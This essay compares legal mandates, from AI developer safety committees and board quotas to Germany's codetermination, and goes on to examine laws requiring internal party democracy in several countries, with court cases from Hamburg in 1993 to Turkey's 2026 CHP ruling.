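CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law* reports that the department objected to Colorado's law on equality grounds, because it made companies guard against unintended discrimination but exempted efforts to increase diversity. Colorado's retreat left that argument undecided too, but California's best-known attempt to decide who sits on boards had already been struck down under equality law.

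SB 826, passed in 2018, required listed companies with headquarters in California to have at least one woman on the board by the end of 2019. By the end of 2021 a board with five directors needed two women, and a larger board needed three. The fine was $100,000 for a first violation and $300,000 for later ones. Governor Jerry Brown signed the bill but admitted that its flaws might prove fatal.

In May 2022, after a trial in *Crest v. Padilla*, a Los Angeles judge struck down California's quota for women on corporate boards. California's constitution subjects laws that treat people differently by sex to strict scrutiny, and the state had not proved that it needed the quota to remedy specific, unlawful discrimination. Another judge had rejected a similar quota for racial minorities and LGBT people a month earlier. The *Crest* ruling rested on equality grounds, so it did not settle whether California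 could regulate the boards of Delaware companies.

Most requirements for a safety committee would not raise this problem. A rule that members must understand AI safety, or own no shares in the developer, does not classify people by sex or race, so a court would ask only whether it was rational. A citizenship requirement would be riskier. A state might want only American citizens to see a developer's most sensitive secrets, but courts usually apply strict scrutiny when a state excludes foreigners who live there lawfully. The requirement would also exclude some of the best-qualified researchers.

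### Germany's worker directors

German law intervenes in corporate boards much more than any American AI law does. A 1976 act gave employees of companies with more than 2,000 workers half the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. The chair has a second vote in a deadlock, and the shareholders' side can ultimately choose the chair.

Companies and employers' associations complained that the act violated their rights to property and freedom of association. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld it on 1 March 1979. The German constitution states that property entails obligations, and the court reasoned that legislators have more freedom to regulate property when its use affects many other people. Shares in a large company give their owners power over thousands of employees. Shareholders also kept the final say through the chair's second vote. The court left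 open whether a law giving shareholders and employees completely equal power would be constitutional.

The judges accepted that nobody could be sure how the act would work. They let the legislature rely on a reasonable forecast, but expected it to correct the law if the forecast proved wrong. Courts could sensibly take the same approach to laws requiring AI safety committees, whose effects are at least as uncertain.

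The ruling is only a partial guide for the United States. Germany's national parliament writes its company law, so the court did not have to decide which state's law governs a company, as an American court might with Delaware and California. German law also allows quotas that American courts reject. Since 2016, women and men have each had to hold at least 30 percent of the supervisory board seats at listed companies where employees have half the seats. But the German case suggests that a constitution can protect shareholders' property and still let a legislature give other people a real say in how a company is run. The obstacles to requiring a safety committee in the United States depend less on property rights than on which government imposes the requirement, and how.

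The following ratings are for the United States, and those for published information could change when the Ninth Circuit decides xAI's appeal.

| Mandate | Legal exposure | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Congress requires a board safety committee | Low | It has already required audit and risk committees |
| Delaware requires one at its own companies | Low | *CTS* supports the chartering state, though companies can leave |
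| California gives a Delaware company's committee a veto | High | Internal affairs doctrine |
| California requires independent approval before a release in the state | Medium | It regulates an activity, but burdens on other states and free speech remain open questions |
| A federal agency requires a committee without a clear statute | High | *Business Roundtable* and the Nasdaq ruling |
| A state requires a yearly compliance audit | Low, until Congress acts | Mostly conduct, but the FRONTIER Act might preempt it |
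| A developer must publish the auditor's criticism | Medium | Compelled speech that undercuts the company's message |
| A developer must publish a training-data summary | Low to medium | Mostly facts about its own product, but xAI's appeal is pending |
| A developer must publish its existing safety procedures | Medium | Mostly factual, but mixed with judgements about risk |
| A developer must publish predictions of catastrophic risk | High in the Ninth Circuit, uncertain elsewhere | They resemble the climate-risk reports in *Sanchez* |
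| A state sets a quota for directors by sex or race | High | Equality law |
| Safety directors must be independent or have expertise | Low under equality law | No suspect classification, though the internal affairs doctrine still limits which state may require it |

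## Laws that require political parties to be democratic inside

Judges and legislators have argued for about a century over how far the law may regulate a political party's internal affairs. Germany has required its parties to be internally democratic since 1949, 27 years before it gave workers half the seats on large companies' supervisory boards. The United States bars its states from imposing most of what Germany requires of parties.

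Internal party democracy is members' control, through votes and fair procedures, of a party's leaders, candidates and rules. It has four parts:

- Leaders: members, or delegates they elect, choose the people who run the party and can replace them.
- Candidates: members decide who stands for public office under the party's name.
- Rules: members approve the party's constitution and programme.
- Disputes: a member who faces expulsion gets a fair hearing from someone other than the accuser.

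A party can have only some of these, or almost none. Geert Wilders founded the Dutch Party for Freedom in 2006 with himself as its only individual member, so even its members of parliament had no vote on who led it.

### Michels and the rule of the few

The German sociologist Robert Michels argued in his 1911 book *Political Parties* that large organisations always drift towards rule by a few. He concentrated on Germany's Social Democrats, reasoning that if a small group ran a party that preached equality, other organisations were unlikely to do better.

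He thought this happened gradually, without anyone planning it. Hundreds of thousands of members can't meet to settle daily business, so they hand it to full-time officials. The officials become skilled at negotiating and public speaking, and they control the party's money, newspapers and agenda. Most members are busy and glad to let them do the work. Officials who used to work in factories don't want to lose their salary and status and go back, so they grow cautious and start to treat the party's survival as its purpose. "Who says organization, says oligarchy," Michels wrote, and his claim became known as the iron law of oligarchy.

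If Michels was right, a law that makes parties hold elections will achieve little, because the leaders will win them. But his "law" has exceptions. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied an American printers' union in which two organised factions had competed for decades and regularly replaced each other in office through elections. The faction out of office could reach the members without the leaders' help. So a good test of a party law is whether it helps opponents put forward candidates and arguments, as well as whether it requires a vote.

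The law takes three broad approaches. The German and Spanish constitutions require parties to be democratic internally. The US Constitution mostly protects a party's freedom to organise itself. British courts enforce whatever rules the party has adopted.

| Country | Leaders | Candidates | Rules | Disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Secret vote at least every two years | Secret vote | The party convention decides | Independent party tribunals, with an appeal |
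| Spain | Free and secret vote | Left to the party | The party decides, with an assembly of members or delegates as its highest body | A hearing, reasons and an internal appeal |
| United States | Left to the party | A state may require a primary or a convention | Left to the party | Courts seldom intervene, except against racial exclusion from voting |
| Britain | As the party's rules provide | As the party's rules provide | As the party's rules provide | Courts enforce the party's rules as a contract |

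### Where the constitution commands it

Under Article 21 of Germany's constitution, political parties' "internal organisation must conform to democratic principles" (*Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany*, 1949, English text from the Bundeswahlleiterin, the federal election authority). The drafters had lived under the Nazi party, whose leader had the final say and whose officials owed their posts to their superiors. Schneider's *Political Parties and the German Basic Law of 1949* counts the attention to parties among the constitution's unique features.

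The article left the details to ordinary legislation, which took another 18 years to pass. The Bundestag's *Act on Political Parties* (1967) covers all four parts of internal democracy, mostly by requiring parties to have certain bodies and hold certain votes. A law that did this to companies would be called a structural mandate.

An assembly of members or their delegates is a party's highest body and must meet at least once every two calendar years. It elects the chair and the executive committee by secret ballot, and it decides on the programme, the party's constitution and membership fees. People who sit on the executive committee because of some other office, such as members of parliament, may hold at most a fifth of its seats. If the assembly votes to dissolve the party or merge it with another, the whole membership must vote on the decision.

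In Germany, a party may turn away any applicant without giving a reason, but it may not close its doors to all new members, so Wilders could not have run his party the same way there. A party may expel a member only if the member deliberately broke its constitution or seriously violated its principles or rules, and did the party serious damage. A tribunal decides in writing, and the member can appeal to a higher one. Tribunal judges may not sit on the party's executive committee, work for the party or receive a regular income from it.

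Some of the act's provisions directly help opponents of the leadership. Members and delegates have equal votes. The rules for proposing motions must allow adequate discussion of minority proposals, and no other party body can bind delegates' votes. Parties must choose their candidates for parliament by secret ballot, though the act leaves the rest of the procedure to the electoral laws and the parties themselves.

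The act requires parties to send their constitutions to the federal returning officer, who must let the public read them but doesn't judge whether they are democratic. The act has no inspector, so enforcement depends on members complaining, first to the party's tribunals and then to the courts.

Spain has a rule similar to Germany's. Article 6 of its 1978 constitution, written after almost four decades of dictatorship under a single legal party, requires parties' internal structure and operation to be democratic. Under Organic Law 6/2002, a party's highest body must be an assembly of its members or their delegates, and its governing bodies must be elected by free and secret vote. Members have a right to information about the party's finances and can challenge decisions that break the law or the party's own rules.

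But the Spanish law leaves the choice of parliamentary candidates to the parties. This is a large gap, because Spaniards elect the lower house of parliament from closed lists. Voters pick a party and can't change the order of its candidates, so whoever a big party puts at the top of its list is practically certain of a seat. The 2002 law is much better known for its provisions on banning parties, which Spain used in 2003 against Batasuna, a Basque party that the courts linked to the armed group ETA.

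### The election that Hamburg had to repeat

On 4 May 1993, Hamburg's constitutional court annulled a state election because one party had chosen its candidates undemocratically. The ruling was probably the most drastic step any court has taken to enforce internal party democracy.

The party was the Christian Democratic Union (CDU), then the main opposition in the city-state. Its delegates had met on 26 January 1991 to choose candidates for the June election from a list drawn up by selection committees. Under the party's rules, a group of 15 delegates could propose someone else, but only after the assembly had voted down the committee's proposal twice. From sixth place down, the candidates were grouped in fixed blocks of ten.

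A delegate who objected to the candidate in twelfth place had to persuade a majority to reject everyone from sixth to fifteenth place, twice, before anyone could suggest a replacement. The other nine candidates and their friends had good reason to stop her.

Five CDU members, including Markus Wegner, challenged the result. *Eine Entscheidung mit Donnerhall* (Strate 2017), a German article by one of their lawyers, quotes the judgment at length. The judges accepted voting in blocks if delegates were free to make a different proposal and nobody had one. But they found that the blocks, combined with the limit on counter-proposals, left the delegates no real choice. The CDU had therefore not held an election in the sense of the electoral law, and officials should have refused its list. The party told the court that it had since changed its rules to let delegates make a counter-proposal after one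 rejection instead of two, but this did not persuade the judges.

The other parties' members also lost their seats, for a less obvious reason. The court reasoned that the state's returning officer had known about doubts over the CDU's methods for years but had made only a rough check. By accepting the list, she had led voters to trust that the party had chosen its candidates democratically. If they had known the truth, many would have stayed at home or voted for another party, and the seats would probably have been distributed differently.

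Claus Arndt, a constitutional lawyer, thought that only the party at fault should have lost its seats. He pointed out that when the Federal Constitutional Court banned the neo-Nazi Socialist Reich Party in 1952, it removed only that party's members from their parliaments. This seems fairer to the other parties, but the CDU had won about a third of the vote, and removing all its members would have left those voters without representatives and the government almost without opposition. A new election was the better remedy, even if innocent people had to campaign again.

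The old parliament kept working until that election in September 1993. By then Wegner had founded his own party, which won eight seats. The Social Democrats lost their majority and needed Wegner's party to stay in government, although the court had not criticised how they selected their candidates.

Strate admires the ruling but admits it contained no new principle. Earlier judgments had established what internal democracy required, and the Hamburg judges were unusual only in acting on it. He adds that courts in other German states have not always been as bold.

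### Britain enforces the party's own rules

British law has no general requirement that parties be democratic internally. Judges have treated the Labour Party as an unincorporated association, the same legal form as many football clubs and religious groups. The standard definition of such an association comes from a 1981 case about the Conservatives. As quoted in Solicitors Journal's *Labour v Labour*, it describes people "bound together" by mutual duties under rules that identify who controls the organisation. The rules are a contract, and a member who thinks the party has broken them can sue.

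Five new members of Labour did so in the summer of 2016. According to the judgment in *Evangelou v McNicol* (Hickinbottom, 2016), the party's leader, Jeremy Corbyn, lost a vote of no confidence among Labour's members of parliament on 28 June. On 11 July Angela Eagle announced that she would stand against him, with enough support to trigger a leadership election. Labour's National Executive Committee met the next day and decided that only people who had been members for at least six months could vote.

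The five had joined after the cut-off date of 12 January. They argued that the rules gave every member a vote and that the committee had no power to take it away. Hickinbottom, the High Court judge, agreed with them on 8 August, but the Court of Appeal overturned his ruling four days later. The judges saw the case as "a pure point of law" about the meaning of the rule book (Beatson 2016, *Christine Evangelou and others v Iain McNicol*). Under the rule book, the committee would define the "precise eligibility criteria", and the judges thought this included the power to set a date in the past. The court also refused permission to appeal to the Supreme Court, according to the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2016).

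About 130,000 members lost their vote, according to the Morning Star, a left-wing newspaper, though Corbyn still won with 62 percent. His spokesperson complained that the party had explicitly told these members they could vote. The appeal judges did not have to decide whether it was democratic to exclude so many people after they had paid to join. English contract law stops a committee from using such a power dishonestly or irrationally, but that is a very low standard.

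Members of a British party are only as well protected as its rule book allows, and the party can lawfully give them few rights. For several years, Reform UK was a limited company in which Nigel Farage held most of the shares. He gave them up in 2025 after promising members more control, but no statute required him to.

The main exception is discrimination. The Equality Act 2010 prohibits parties from excluding people because of their race, for example, but it lets them reserve shortlists for women when women are underrepresented in the body the candidates would join.

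### The white primary

American courts first intervened in parties because of race. In Texas in the early twentieth century, the Democratic candidate nearly always won the general election, so the real contest was the primary, where the party chose its candidate. A Black voter who couldn't vote in the primary had no real say in who was elected.

In 1927 the US Supreme Court struck down a Texas statute that excluded Black voters from Democratic primaries. The legislature then gave the party's executive committee the power to decide who could vote in them, and the committee admitted only white Democrats. The court rejected this too, in 1932, because the committee's power came from a statute. The party's state convention then passed its own resolution limiting membership to white citizens, and in 1935 the court accepted that as the choice of a private organisation.

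Nine years later, in *Smith v. Allwright* (1944), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed itself. It held that primaries had become part of the process of choosing public officials, and that Texas regulated them by statute. Excluding Black voters from them was therefore an act of the state, which violated the Fifteenth Amendment's ban on racial discrimination in voting.

Even this ruling seemed not to cover an arrangement among white voters in one Texas county. Since 1889 the Jaybird Democratic Association had held its own vote before the official primary. The association used no state money or election officials, and its winners almost always went on to win the primary and the general election. Its president said its purpose was "good government". In *Terry v. Adams* (1953), Justice Hugo Black recorded the Jaybirds' claim that the Fifteenth Amendment could not apply to them because the state didn't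 regulate their association at all.

The Jaybirds lost, but Justia's *The White Primary* notes that there was no opinion of the court because no line of reasoning had a majority. Some justices thought Texas was responsible because it had allowed the association to duplicate its elections. Others saw the Jaybirds as part of the Democratic Party, which *Smith* already covered.

A majority of delegates at the Texas convention adopted its racial rule, and the Jaybirds chose their candidates by a vote. Internal democracy did not protect the people whom members had voted to exclude, who needed a right that no vote could remove.

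### California's rotating party chairs

By the 1980s California regulated its parties in detail. State law fixed the membership of each party's central committee, limited its chair to a single two-year term, and required the post to alternate between northern and southern Californians. It also banned official party bodies from endorsing anyone in a primary. In 1980 Tom Metzger, a Grand Dragon of the Ku Klux Klan, won a Democratic primary for Congress near San Diego, and the ban had kept the party's committees from opposing him.

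Party committees and activists sued, and in *Eu v. San Francisco County Democratic Central Committee* (1989) the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 8–0 that these rules violated the First Amendment. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that freedom of association includes a party's freedom to decide how it is organised and who leads it. The law had forced the Libertarians, for example, to replace their regional branches with county committees.

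Any law that burdens this freedom has to serve a compelling interest. California claimed an interest in the "democratic management" of parties, the aim that Germany wrote into its constitution. Marshall rejected this claim, reasoning that a state may protect the fairness of elections and, as in *Smith*, the civil rights of a party's supporters, but may not intervene to protect a party from itself. California also argued that alternating the chair reduced friction between north and south, but an appeals court had found that the state had not offered "a shred of evidence" that its rules reduced factional fighting.

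California also argued, more persuasively, that the parties had in effect consented to the rules, since Democrats and Republicans ran the legislature and could repeal them at any time. Marshall answered that legislators may care more about re-election than about what their party's committees want, and that California's legislature had often refused the parties' requests. Small parties had few legislators or none. In any case, he wrote, a party's consent would not cure a violation of its members' rights.

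The ruling still allows some rules about party bodies. Ten years earlier, the court had let Washington State require each major party to have a central committee. That statute gave the committee only a few election duties, such as filling vacancies on the ballot, and the party itself chose to give it more. California's statute put the committee in charge of the party's campaigns and specified who could sit on it.

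### No right to a fair chance

Margarita López Torres, a civil court judge in Brooklyn, wanted the courts to do the opposite of what they had done in California. She hoped to be promoted to New York's Supreme Court, the state's main trial court. Voters elect its judges, but each party first picks its candidates at a convention. López Torres said local Democratic leaders turned against her when she refused to hire people they recommended. The party's conventions passed her over in 1997, 2002 and 2003.

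Party members elect the delegates to these conventions from the state's 150 assembly districts. A candidate for delegate must collect up to 500 signatures from party members within 37 days. The state has 12 judicial districts, each covering 12 to 13 assembly districts on average. An outsider who wanted a friendly candidate for delegate in every assembly district of an average judicial district would have to organise about a dozen petitions and could need more than 6,000 signatures. The same person would need at most 4,000 signatures to get on the November ballot without a party. The party leadership has an organisation that does this work every year, which is the advantage Michels described.

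Two lower courts agreed with López Torres that candidates had a right to a "realistic opportunity" to take part, and ordered primaries until the legislature changed the law. Charles, Chemerinsky and other law professors supported her in the Supreme Court with the *Brief of Amici Curiae Law Professors*.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Lopez Torres in *New York State Bd. of Elections v. Lopez Torres* (2008). Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that New York's requirements were reasonable, and that her real complaint was that the delegates preferred the leadership's choices. The Constitution, he wrote, gives nobody a right to a "fair shot" at a party's nomination. He argued that judges would have no sensible way to decide how much of a chance was fair, but that a legislature could require primaries, as New York had done between 1911 and 1921.

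Scalia was also unmoved by one party's dominance in many of the districts. A party usually dominates, he wrote, because voters like its positions and candidates. That is a weak answer to someone who lost the nomination, because voters can prefer Democrats to Republicans without approving of how Democratic leaders choose judges.

Some of the justices who ruled against her did not defend the system. Justice John Paul Stevens stressed that a bad law can still be constitutional, and recalled that his former colleague Marshall used to say the Constitution does not prohibit "stupid laws". Justice Anthony Kennedy would have taken her claim much more seriously if the convention had been the only way onto the ballot.

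### How the American cases fit together

Under Scalia's opinion in *Lopez Torres*, a party is free to organise itself, but it has less freedom when the state gives it a role in elections. This mostly explains why judges could stop a private club in Texas from choosing its own voters, but could not let California limit how long a party chair serves.

New York puts a party's nominees on the ballot automatically, so it may insist that the party choose them in a primary or at a convention. This power has limits. In *California Democratic Party v. Jones* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down California's "blanket" primary, in which supporters of any party could help choose the Democrats' candidate. A party chair holds no public office and does not appear on the ballot, so ballot access gives the state no reason to decide who gets the job.

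*Lopez Torres* adds that a state's power to make parties more open does not give party members a right to demand openness. The constitution protects a party's freedom from the state, so a member who loses an internal fight can't use that freedom against the party's leaders.

The Jaybirds don't fit Scalia's principle perfectly, because they took their role in elections without Texas giving it to them. A more accurate principle is that the Constitution forbids racial exclusion from any internal party vote that effectively decides who holds public office, whoever runs the vote and whether or not the state arranged it.

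The line between a party's internal business and its role in elections is also less clear than the judges suggest, because a party chair who helps decide where campaign money goes may influence who wins a primary. But the American courts would rather accept some unfairness inside parties than let the politicians in power decide how their opponents organise.

### Should the law leave parties alone?

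Two American law professors defended that preference more fully in 2001. Nathaniel Persily argued in *Toward a Functional Defense of Political Party Autonomy* that courts should protect parties because strong parties serve democracy by giving voters distinct programmes to choose from and competing to win majorities. State legislators who regulate parties may be trying to protect their own seats.

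In *Private Parties with Public Purposes*, Samuel Issacharoff argues that courts should ask how a rule affects competition between parties, more than whether a party is public or private. This explains the American cases fairly well. By that standard, judges were right to intervene when the Jaybirds closed off the only election that mattered. They were also right to strike down California's blanket primary, which threatened to make the parties more alike by letting outsiders choose their candidates.

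Both professors were developing an older idea. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote in 1942 that democracy is found "between the parties" and not inside them. On this view, voters don't need a say in how a party is run if they can choose another, just as customers don't need a vote on a shop's management if they can shop elsewhere. Party members are also a small and unusually committed part of the electorate. If they make all the party's decisions, they may choose leaders and candidates whom most voters dislike.

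The argument for party autonomy depends on voters having an alternative, and it is easiest to defend when they can still reject the particular person a party has chosen. But in Texas at the time of *Smith*, as in many American districts today, the winner of one party's nomination was almost sure to win the seat. Closed lists have a similar effect in Spain, as they did in Hamburg in 1991, because the party decides who will fill the seats it wins, even when parties compete fiercely for votes.

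Supporters of regulation add that parties receive public benefits, such as a reserved place on the ballot in New York or state funding in Germany, and that the public can fairly ask for something in return. Daniel Lowenstein, another law professor, criticized the American approach for a different reason in 1993. He doubted that the major parties needed judges to protect them from legislatures that their own members controlled. When one wing of a party challenges a law that another wing passed, a judge who invokes the party's freedom is really choosing between the two wings. This argument is strong for the Democrats and Republicans, but it doesn't apply to the Libertarians, whose members don't control legislatures.

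Jaffe (2008), a lawyer writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that parties get into constitutional trouble because the state uses them as gatekeepers to the ballot. Jaffe proposed that the state take that role away and then treat parties as strictly private associations. California has moved some way in this direction. Under a system that its voters approved in 2010, all candidates for most offices run in a single primary, and the top two go on to the general election, whatever their party. A party can endorse whom it likes but no longer controls who appears on the November ballot. This would be harder to copy in a country with party lists, because someone has to choose the candidates on each list.

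The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, takes a position between the German and American ones. Its *Code of Good Practice in the Field of Political Parties* (2009) calls on parties to involve members in choosing leaders and candidates. In 2010, the Commission and Europe's main election-monitoring office issued guidelines on party regulation, revised in 2020, that are aimed mainly at governments. Under these guidelines, a law may set some basic requirements for internal democracy, but states should not interfere too much with how parties manage their own affairs.

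By that standard, Germany's rules on secret ballots and independent tribunals look acceptable, but California's rule on alternating chairs does not. The guidance is less helpful for a case like Hamburg's, where the party held every vote the law required but its leaders' candidates were almost impossible to replace. To prevent this, a legislature has to protect the right to propose other candidates, which takes a more detailed rule than a duty to hold elections.

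## What the party laws changed, and what carries over to companies

A detailed rule about counter-proposals is worth the trouble only if it changes how parties behave. Political scientists have described party rules in dozens of countries but have had much less success showing that a law made any party more democratic.

Laws about politics can easily backfire. Katz (2022), in *Reform of Parties Through Legal Regulation*, gives the example of Israel, which decided in 1992 to let voters elect the prime minister directly. Parties had scrambled for posts and favours in the 1990 government crisis, and legislators wanted to weaken the small ones. But voters could now pick a prime minister from a big party and still vote for a small party, so the small parties grew stronger. Israel later returned to the old system.

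### How researchers score a party

Van Biezen and Piccio (2013), in *Shaping Intra-Party Democracy*, compared what party laws and constitutions in 33 European democracies say about parties' internal affairs. Citing their work, von dem Berge and Poguntke (2017), in *Varieties of Intra-Party Democracy*, report that fewer than half of Europe's party laws required internal democracy, though the requirement was becoming more common. Researchers can therefore compare many countries that have the requirement with many that don't, provided they can measure how democratic a party is.

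Von dem Berge and Poguntke built such a measure from the Political Party Database, a survey of 122 parties in 19 democracies. Poguntke, Scarrow and colleagues had presented the survey's first findings. Parties are scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores if more of their members take part in decisions. The score is the average of three parts: who decides the programme, who chooses the leaders and candidates, and how the party divides power among its bodies. On the manifesto, for example, a party gets 1 if its congress has the final vote, 0.5 if its members of parliament do, 0.25 if the executive committee does and 0 if the leader does.

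This index covers decisions that people discuss and make in meetings. A separate index covers ballots of the whole membership, because a member voting alone at home can only choose between options someone else drafted. About 43 percent of the parties held no such ballots. On the meeting-based index, every scored party got at least 0.26. Geert Wilders's one-member Party for Freedom got no score.

In that work, the researchers did not aim to test whether the law raised anyone's score, and later scores by Brause and Poguntke suggest that such a test would be hard.

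| Party | Country | Meeting-based score | Does the law require internal democracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour Party | Norway | 0.70 | No |
| Peoples Democratic Party | Nigeria | 0.70 | Yes |
| All Progressives Congress | Nigeria | 0.66 | Yes |
| Popular Force | Peru | 0.66 | Yes |
| Peruvians for Change | Peru | 0.74 | Yes |

All nine Norwegian parties scored between 0.70 and 0.79, although no law required them to be democratic. Peruvians for Change scored higher than Norway's Labour Party, although it was largely the vehicle of one man, Pedro Pablo Kuczynski. Its Spanish name misspelled the word for "change" so that the party's initials would match his. The index uses evidence of what parties do where researchers have it and otherwise relies on their statutes, so a party can get a respectable score by having good statutes.

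Even if parties in countries with a legal duty scored higher on average, part of the correlation would be almost automatic, because the law dictates some of the party statutes that the index counts. Parties that were already democratic may also have written their habits into law, since parties control the legislatures that pass party laws. Ideally, a researcher would compare the same parties before and after a new duty, but the database's first round covers them only once, between 2011 and 2014.

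### What changed over forty years

Pizzimenti, Piccio and Masi (2024) did follow parties over time in *Does regulation matter?*, comparing 19 parties in four countries at three dates. They expected heavier regulation to make a country's parties more alike. Their index runs from 0 (identical) to 1 and measures how much a country's parties differ in funding, treatment of members and structure.

| Country | Difference between parties, 1970 | 1990 | 2010 |
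|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Netherlands | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Sweden | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| United Kingdom | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

Contrary to the researchers' expectations, more intense regulation went with larger differences between parties, with a correlation of 0.69. Germany was the exception. Its parties became much more alike, but only decades after the main laws.

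The correlation comes from just 12 data points, and the measure of regulation is odd. It multiplies how much party law a country has by how often the country has recently changed it, so a strict law that nobody amends counts as no regulation. Sweden had far more party law than the Netherlands in 2010 but scored zero because it had passed no major reform in the previous two decades. The study also measures how similar a country's parties are to each other, and they could all be equally autocratic.

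Bolleyer, Correa and Gauja, in *Political Party Juridification in European Democracies*, come closer to showing an effect of the law. They compared how parties in four European democracies handle internal disputes. Where the law did little to regulate parties' internal affairs, their procedures varied with their ideology, but where statutes constrained those affairs, parties of every ideology copied legal safeguards into their own rules and went beyond what the law required. So a legal duty may lead parties to adopt more written safeguards than it requires, although a party with excellent written rules can still hold an unfair hearing.

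Researchers also disagree about what internal votes achieve. Poguntke, Scarrow and Webb (2025) describe a sceptical view that the rules for choosing leaders are "mainly window dressing", because politicians usually settle the outcome before anyone votes. But *Intra-party decision making in contemporary Europe*, a study of 26 countries, found little evidence that contests are less competitive when party members vote.

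These studies leave open whether the duty works on average. Individual cases can at least show how it fails.

### Nigeria and Kenya: primaries on paper

Nigeria's Electoral Act of 2022 required parties to choose their candidates in primaries or by written consensus. On 28 May 2022 Bashir Machina won the All Progressives Congress primary for a Senate seat in Yobe State, unopposed. Ahmad Lawan, the president of the Senate, held the seat but did not enter the primary because he was seeking the party's nomination for president of Nigeria. After he lost that contest in June, the party named him as its Senate candidate, saying it had held another primary on 9 June.

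Two courts ruled for Machina, but in February 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against him by three votes to two. Because Machina had alleged fraud, the majority held that he should have brought a type of lawsuit in which witnesses testify. The majority had a fair argument, since judges shouldn't find fraud from written statements alone. Still, the party had replaced the winner of the primary with Lawan, who never entered it, and Lawan kept the nomination and won the seat.

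Nigerian courts have sometimes been much stricter. In 2019 the Supreme Court found that the same party had held no valid primaries in Zamfara State and treated all its votes there as wasted. Its candidate for governor had received about 535,000 votes, but the runner-up became governor with about 189,000. Hamburg's court had ordered a new election in a similar situation, which was fairer to the voters. Defenders of the Nigerian ruling can reply that a party without a valid primary had no lawful candidates, and that a milder penalty would have let it gain from breaking the law.

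Kenya's 2010 constitution also requires parties to hold fair internal elections, and the country has a special tribunal for party disputes. In April 2017 the governing Jubilee Party cancelled its first day of primaries after polling stations ran short of ballot papers. Anyone who loses an unfair primary has only weeks to get a ruling before the deadline for naming candidates, so judges often have to decide quickly on evidence the party holds.

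### India: a duty with little behind it

India's Election Commission requires a new party's constitution to provide for regular internal elections. But in *Indian National Congress (I) v. Institute of Social Welfare* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the commission has no general power to deregister a party for misconduct. The case arose because a group in Kerala wanted the commission to deregister parties that had called illegal general strikes. The court allowed a few exceptions, such as when a party had obtained its registration by fraud or the government had banned it.

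The judges had good reason for restraint, because Parliament had not given the commission this power and officials who can close a party for misconduct can decide an election. But the ruling also lets parties treat the duty lightly. The Congress party went 22 years, until October 2022, without a contested election for its president. When the YSR Congress, a regional party, reportedly made its leader president for life that year, the commission told it that a permanent post was undemocratic and asked it to deny the reports publicly. The commission has mostly relied on letters, though it can withdraw some privileges from a large party that disobeys its instructions, such as a reserved election symbol.

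In 2025 the commission removed 808 small parties that had not contested an election for six years from the register. It could check this in its own records, but those records can't show whether a leader re-elected unopposed would have let anyone stand against him.

### Pakistan: the party that lost its symbol

Pakistan has the strong sanction that India lacks. Under its Elections Act of 2017, a party must elect its officers at least every five years. If it doesn't certify that it has, the Election Commission can refuse it an election symbol, which many voters rely on because they can't read the names on the ballot.

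Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf (PTI) is the party of Imran Khan, a former prime minister who was in prison by November 2023. That month the commission rejected the internal elections PTI had held the year before and ordered new ones within 20 days. PTI held them, and its candidates won unopposed. The commission rejected these too, and on 13 January 2024, 26 days before the general election, the Supreme Court agreed that PTI should lose its symbol, a cricket bat.

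PTI's candidates had to stand as independents, each with a different symbol. They still won more seats than any party. But the National Assembly has 70 further seats, reserved for women and religious minorities, which are shared among the parties. In July 2024 Pakistan's Supreme Court ruled that PTI was entitled to its share, but it reversed that ruling in June 2025.

The January decision has a serious defence. Fourteen people who said they were members had complained about PTI's internal elections. The judges also pointed out that the commission first asked about overdue elections in 2021, when Khan was still prime minister, so it is unlikely to have invented the issue to hurt him in opposition. A member's right to vote on the leadership also means little if the party faces no penalty for ignoring it.

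The penalty, however, fell on millions of voters who had no part in the violation. The commission was also much more lenient with the Awami National Party that same month, fining it 20,000 rupees (less than $100) for holding its internal elections late and letting it keep its symbol. The cases were not identical, because PTI had already had a second chance. But a law that lets officials choose between a token fine and a crippling penalty gives them a great deal of power over an election.

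### Turkey: a court replaces the opposition's leader

Turkey's constitution, like Germany's, requires parties to follow democratic principles internally. The main opposition party, the Republican People's Party (CHP), held a congress on 4 and 5 November 2023, where Özgür Özel defeated Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu, its leader for 13 years. Kılıçdaroğlu congratulated him. The CHP came first nationally in the local elections of March 2024.

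In early 2025 several CHP members, including former mayor Lütfü Savaş, asked a court to annul the congress, saying someone had bribed delegates. The court dismissed their suits as moot in October because the party had since re-elected Özel, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkish court suspends CHP leadership, reinstates former chairman Kılıçdaroğlu*.

On 21 May 2026 an appeals court in Ankara reversed that decision. It declared the congress void from the start, suspended Özel and put Kılıçdaroğlu and his old team back in charge until the ruling became final. BirGün's *Trustee appointed for the opposition* (2026) reports that the judges were unanimous and also annulled the party's 2023 congress in Istanbul.

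The bribes the court listed included cash, iPhones, supermarket gift cards and promises of jobs in towns run by the CHP. The public evidence is mostly testimony, and nobody has published bank records or recordings that tie a payment to the vote, according to *Court Annuls CHP's 2023 Leadership Congress, Reinstates Kılıçdaroğlu*.

Kılıçdaroğlu's supporters say the ruling restored "legal and political legitimacy" to the party. In Anadolu Agency's *Turkish opposition CHP factions clash after court reinstates Kilicdaroglu as chairman*, Savaş said he sued because the leadership had not answered President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's repeated claims that the congress was "tainted". If delegates did sell their votes, the members were cheated, and annulling the result is what a law on internal democracy ought to do. The CHP is not the only party to have lost a congress this way, since in June a court also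 annulled the 2023 congress of the much smaller Anavatan Party, according to Cumhuriyet's *Bir parti hakkında daha 'mutlak butlan' kararı verildi* (2026).

The case for suspicion is stronger. Between the CHP's election victory and the ruling, the authorities detained or arrested more than 20 of the party's mayors and hundreds of municipal officials. The president and parliament choose the council that appoints and transfers Turkey's judges. The remedy also went much further than the alleged fraud, because it removed a leader whom the party had since re-elected.

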